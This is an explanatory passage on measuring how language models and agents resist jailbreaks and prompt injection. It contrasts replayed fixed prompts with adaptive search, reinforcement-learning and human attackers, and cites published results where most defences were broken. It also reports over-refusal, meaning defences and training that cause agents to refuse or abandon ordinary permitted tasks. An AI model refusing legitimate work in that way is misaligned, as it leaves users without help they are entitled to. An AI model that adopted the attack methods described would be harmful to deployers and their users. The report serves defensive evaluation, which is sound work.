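The first reason is weaker than it seems, because an attacker that writes better might well help PAP more than TAP. PAP depends on one well-written message, while TAP can make up for poor writing by trying several prompts. Franco also describes the TAP gap between the two Fable models as "exactly zero" among answered attempts, but the study's table gives 9.74% and 12.07%. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size, and says testing Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter.

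The scoring model changed too. For TAP on Fable 5.1, the attacker model also scored the answers, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of the attempts that model flagged. In the earlier TAP tests, the panel confirmed between 54% and 60%. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest cases. If so, it probably missed some real successes, and the panel couldn't correct this because it reviewed only flagged attempts. That would make Fable 5.1 look safer, which is the opposite of the effect of a stronger attacker.

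In this study, Franco reran the attack methods on matched requests rather than replaying existing prompts. For three of the four attack families, an attacker model wrote new prompts for each target. h4rm3l came closest to using a fixed prompt set, since it applied the same changes to the same requests for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

A replay could separate the effect of the attacker from that of the target. PAP doesn't use the target's answers, so Franco could take all 7,826 persuasive prompts that the newer attacker wrote for Fable 5.1, including the failures, and send them unchanged to Fable 5. Neither model would have influenced the choice or wording of the prompts. If the success rate on Fable 5 stayed near 0.4%, Fable 5.1 would be more vulnerable to these prompts, subject to the judges' errors. A rise to nearly 8% would suggest that the newer attacker caused most of the gap.

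## What does a low replay success rate say about robustness?

One confirmed success is enough to prove that someone can break the target as currently configured, but a replay with no successes shows only that these prompts failed on this occasion. For example, if the old attack texts 9, 12 and 17 all fail against the shop's updated chatbot, a fourth attack could still get the marker word from it.

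### What zero successes can rule out

We can put a number on a run of failures. Suppose the prompts come at random from a large collection, and each has a probability $p$ of succeeding. The chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If all 100 replayed prompts fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3%. If the true rate were higher, 100 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For any large set of prompts with no successes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

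The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 100 prompts are five templates with 20 variants each, and the variants of a template succeed or fail together, $n$ is 5 and the limit is about 45%. The shop's 30 failed generations would give a limit of 9.5% if they were independent, but they come from only three prompts. Counting each prompt once gives a limit of 63%.

Even the 3% limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. In a replay set, these are attacks that one scanner recorded as successful on an earlier version, which developers are most likely to have fixed. The 3% figure also doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve. If 3% of such prompts work, someone who tries another 100 has a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can choose new prompts will also look for the best one, which may work every time even if the average success rate across the replay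 set is close to zero.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how far fixed prompts can mislead. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had success rates near zero in their developers' own tests. The defences were of four kinds:

- **Prompting** (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) adds instructions or markers that help the model keep to its task or its rules.
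- **Training** (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering** (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) uses a separate model to block suspicious text.
- **Secret checks** (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb.

The team used four kinds of attacker. The first used the model's gradients to improve an attack, as GCG does. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. The third was a search program that had a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team chose the attackers it thought most likely to succeed.

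Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The published attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks. The search program raised it to 96%. The trained attacker succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. PIGuard did better than most, but the search program broke it in 71% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

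The paper also gives results for AgentDojo's own fixed attack, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
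| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show that a zero success rate can be weak evidence of robustness. The fixed attack failed in all eight configurations, including the one with no defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The search program succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. The search used 80 cases, and if the fixed attack ran on the same 80, the formula gives an upper limit of 3.7% on its success rate. But all the cases used one attack template. Counted as a single observation, they give a limit of 95%, which is consistent with what the search found.

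In the human competition, 0.2% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, set to medium reasoning. A tester who replayed 100 of all these submissions at random would have had an 82% chance of picking none that had worked, even though the competitors had broken the system. Across the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

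#### What the comparison leaves open

Some of the gap comes from repetition. The fixed attack had one version per case, while the search could make up to 800 queries and needed only one success. Successful searches took medians of 13 to 46 queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 for GPT-5 Mini. A shop that locks an account after five suspicious messages would still stop many of these searches, unless the attacker could practise elsewhere first.

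Knowing the defence also helps the attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B with MELON, the search broke 76% of the cases when the attacker model had no information about the defence and 95% when it had MELON's full details.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks and attackers differed. They also left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection in that text can't change the plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit fewer tasks, but their protection comes from their design and doesn't depend on whether anyone has tried the right prompt. Similarly, removing the shop agent's permission to edit orders would prevent the tag attack, however an attacker worded it.

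Adaptive attacks have also exposed weaknesses in other defences that had looked secure. JBShield, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal representations, had a published attack success rate of 0% in some settings. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports an attack designed specifically against it, with an average success rate of 46.2%.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

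*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven of the same 12 defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks, using two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each defence, the study took the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama, the gap was 11.5 points.

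These gaps don't measure the effect of adaptation alone. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. The undefended Qwen model is a rough control. Its highest rate also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, although it had no defence to get around. About 11 of the 20 points could therefore come from easier cases and repeated attempts.

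The average across all attacks of each type is more revealing.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
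| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| RETA (the team's own) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Without a defence, the average fixed and adaptive rates are almost the same on both models. With PIGuard, the adaptive rate is about ten times the fixed rate on Qwen and more than seven times on Llama. Of the seven existing defences, PIGuard had the lowest fixed rate and the highest adaptive rate on both models. A team that chose a defence by replaying known injections would have picked PIGuard, which did worst against attackers who could change their wording.

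Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, did equally well in both tests, but that may be because the attackers were allowed few queries. The limits the study states range from 80 to 260 queries per case. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 and broke the same defence in at least 69% of cases on each of four other models.

The same caution applies to RETA, He and colleagues' defence. Its worst result on Qwen was against a search attack that succeeded in three of 40 cases, which puts the 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate in similar cases at about 18%. All six attacks were general methods that adjusted to RETA's responses. The study did not include an attack designed around RETA's particular weaknesses, like the one Derya and Sunar designed for JBShield.

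### Why old prompts stop working

Developers may block the exact wording of an attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which rates models' resistance to jailbreaks, combines techniques from published attacks in new ways rather than relying on word-for-word copies of public prompts, because model providers patch the prompts that circulate widely.

Training on published attacks does more than block their exact wording, but the protection may not extend far beyond the training examples. He et al. fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on safe responses to two sets of injections, one from fixed templates and one from a trained attacker. The average success rate of held-out attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so some of the protection extended to attacks outside the training set. But the success rate of one held-out family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a search attack still worked in 40% of cases, down from 57.5%.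 The trained attacker had found two templates that worked and kept producing variations of them, so the model saw many examples but few strategies.

Training on more varied attacks made the defender more robust. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues trained one defender on fixed attacks and another on attacks from an attacker rewarded for using new strategies. Unfamiliar fixed attacks had a success rate of 26.0% against the first defender and 4.2% against the second. The search attack had success rates of 50.0% and 17.5%, respectively.

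A developer can also build a useful defence from very few examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) gave several defences one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy to use as training data. The best defence, a fine-tuned input filter, cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using unseen variants of the strategies by a factor of more than 15.

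Much of the filter's protection came from the generated attacks. Without them, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Filters based on text patterns also did well on the original strategies, but lost much more of their advantage on the variants.

The factor of 15 is encouraging, but Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, without adapting them to the new filter. The filters that Nasr and colleagues later broke were also models trained on known attacks.

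Finally, an old prompt may fail because the target has become more secure. The replay results can look the same if a patch only blocks one phrase.

### Telling a patch from a stronger defence

The shop can find out which explanation fits by changing one part of the attack at a time. The table shows the results it would expect if each explanation were the only one.

| Why the old prompt fails | Paraphrase | New goal, same template | Unfamiliar kind of attack | New search with an equal budget |
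|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter matches the template's wording | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| The target has learned to protect this one secret | Fails | Works | Fails for this secret | Works for other secrets |
| Training covered this kind of attack | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| The target is more secure in general | Fails | Fails | Works less often than before | Works less often or takes more attempts |

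**Paraphrases** keep an attack's method and goal but change its wording. A paraphrase may be weaker than the original for reasons unrelated to the fix, so the shop should also test each one on the old version of its chatbot. If the success rate of attack text 17 drops from seven in ten on the old version to zero on the new one, but ten paraphrases of it still succeed in 25 of 100 generations, compared with 28 of 100 before, the fix has blocked little more than the original wording.

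**Testing an old template with a new goal** shows whether the developers fixed the method or only protected one target. The shop could add a second banned word, such as TULIP, to a test copy of the system prompt and change attack text 17 to request it. If the attack gets TULIP but not MARIGOLD, the old template still works. Peng and colleagues built this kind of check into their benchmark by using different harmful requests for training and testing.

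**Held-out attacks** are attacks the developers haven't seen. The shop needs more than three prompts for this. With 60 confirmed hits from 20 templates, it could give the developers the hits from ten templates and keep the rest for testing. Splitting the hits at random would put variants of the same template on both sides, so a fix that only covered near-copies of the prompts developers had seen would appear to generalise. Once developers have used a held-out attack to diagnose a problem, it is no longer held out.

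Keeping a benchmark's test set private also protects it from being used as training data. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) builds on a safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts per language, which the industry consortium MLCommons divides into a public practice set and a private official set.

**A new search** is the most demanding of the four tests. The shop should run the same attack program, with the same attacker model and number of queries, on both the old version and the new one. If 200 queries per goal broke 24 of 40 goals before the update and nine afterwards, the new version is harder for this attacker to break. The number of queries needed also matters, because a defence that doesn't stop an attack may still slow it down. In He and colleagues' tests, successful attacks on Qwen took a median of 19 rounds against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign, although the definition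 of a round varied by attack.

A search can also miss attacks that are already known. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections to test defences, sometimes had a lower success rate than a simple fixed injection. This happened mostly with weak defences, which blunt commands could defeat. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the shop should run both the replay set and the new search, and count a goal as broken if either succeeds.

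Even then, a low rate only shows that an attacker with a certain skill and budget usually failed. The human competitors broke every shared scenario, including those that had withstood 800 queries from the search program.

### Replacing the prompts

One answer to ageing prompts is to make new ones regularly. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automated the process:

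1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark.
2. Run several jailbreak methods on four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of attack prompts.
3. Send the pool to all four models and count how many of them each prompt breaks.
4. Keep the 500 prompts that break the most models.
5. Send those 500 prompts unchanged to other models.

The result is a replay set from several source models. An earlier calculation for the shop suggested that choosing attacks that work on more than one model would make the set transfer better, and this study supports that. The selected single-message prompts had an average success rate of 81.8% on ten other models, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts chosen at random from the same pool. HarmBench's original requests, without any jailbreak, had a success rate of 18.4%.

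Prompts with a higher success rate can be worse for comparing models, because the models' scores move closer together when most prompts work on most models. With the selected prompts, 71.1% of the pairs of models had confidence intervals that didn't overlap, compared with 86.7% with randomly chosen prompts. A method that chose the best prompts for each harmful request in turn had an average success rate of 73.3% and separated 84.4% of the pairs.

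Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without any of its original prompts to test whether a new set would lead to the same conclusions. The two versions ranked 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. This consistency makes a rebuilt set useful for interpreting replay results. If an updated chatbot resists the old set but not a new one built in the same way, the developers have probably fixed the old prompts without fixing the weaknesses behind them. If it resists both, the improvement extends at least to other prompts from those attack methods.

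A low replay success rate may not mean that a model is robust to an adaptive attacker. Llama3-8B-RR, which was trained with the technique behind Circuit Breakers, had the lowest success rate of the ten models in the benchmark, at 7.0%. But when Nasr and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, also with requests from HarmBench, their trained attacker succeeded every time. Zhang and colleagues don't present their method as a replacement for red-teaming.

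### What replay does well

Replay takes far fewer queries than an adaptive test. For 80 cases, sending one stored prompt per case takes 80 queries on each combination of model and defence. The search program could use up to 64,000, plus the calls to the models that wrote and scored the attacks, so the shop could probably run a full search only before major releases.

Replay is also easier to repeat than a new search because the stored prompts stay the same. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs of their search program, so a change from one week to the next might come from a lucky search.

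When a replayed prompt succeeds in a regression test, the developers also learn which fix has failed and have the exact prompt that got past it. The shop can act on that without estimating anything about unknown attacks.

Many attackers use jailbreaks they find online. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though determined attackers got past every filter they tested. A replay of public jailbreaks estimates how exposed the shop is to people who copy and paste. A low success rate is good news about that exposure, but it doesn't estimate what a skilled attacker could do.

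*AI Security Leaderboard* likewise treats its fixed attacks as a test of minimal resistance. It notes that these attacks tend to stop revealing new weaknesses in the most robust models, where adaptive attacks can be more effective but cost far more.

### A target that refuses everything also scores zero

If the shop's chatbot answered every message with "I can't help with that", every attack in the replay set would fail, but customers wouldn't get their questions answered either. A tester who looks only at the attack success rate can't tell this chatbot from a secure one.

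A model that refuses everything can still look robust when its responses to attacked prompts are compared with its responses to unmodified ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* measures a "Resilience Gap", the share of acceptable responses to plain harmful requests minus the share after a jailbreak is added. If a model responds acceptably to 95% of the plain requests and 80% of the attacked ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on both, so its gap is zero.

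The shop therefore also needs to test harmless requests. Some should be ordinary questions about orders, and others should look a little like the recorded attacks, because a hasty fix is most likely to block those. For example, "Can you print the returns label?" shares two words with attack text 17, and a crude filter might reject it. If the chatbot answers all of 100 independent harmless questions, the same formula gives an upper limit of 3% for the rate of wrongful refusals, which could still affect many customers.

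Several of the defences in this section look much less appealing when the agent is also tested on ordinary tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and no defence, AgentDojo's agent completed 74% of these tasks. With either PIGuard or Protect AI, it completed 39%, even though PIGuard had the best result of the seven defences against the search program on that model.

For prompt injections, the tester should also check whether the target completes the user's task during the attack. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks rarely succeeded against either PIGuard (3.3%) or MetaSecAlign (3.5%). But under those attacks, the agent finished the user's task 33.8% of the time with PIGuard, 58.5% with MetaSecAlign and 44.5% with no defense. Ideally, the shop's chatbot would ignore the instruction in a delivery note and still answer the customer's question about the order.

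Training can cause over-refusal too. The fine-tuning that lowered the success rate of unfamiliar attacks to 19.6% also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 61.9% to 49.5%. With RETA, the agent completed 60.8%, but it sometimes rejected information it needed just because the information came from an outside source.

Harmless test questions, like attacks, can become less reliable as a test once a filter has been trained on similar ones. Peng and colleagues found that their best filter barely increased refusals of ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. But they had trained the filter on WildChat requests, and they acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result. The shop should keep some of its customers' questions from the developers, as it does with some of the attacks.
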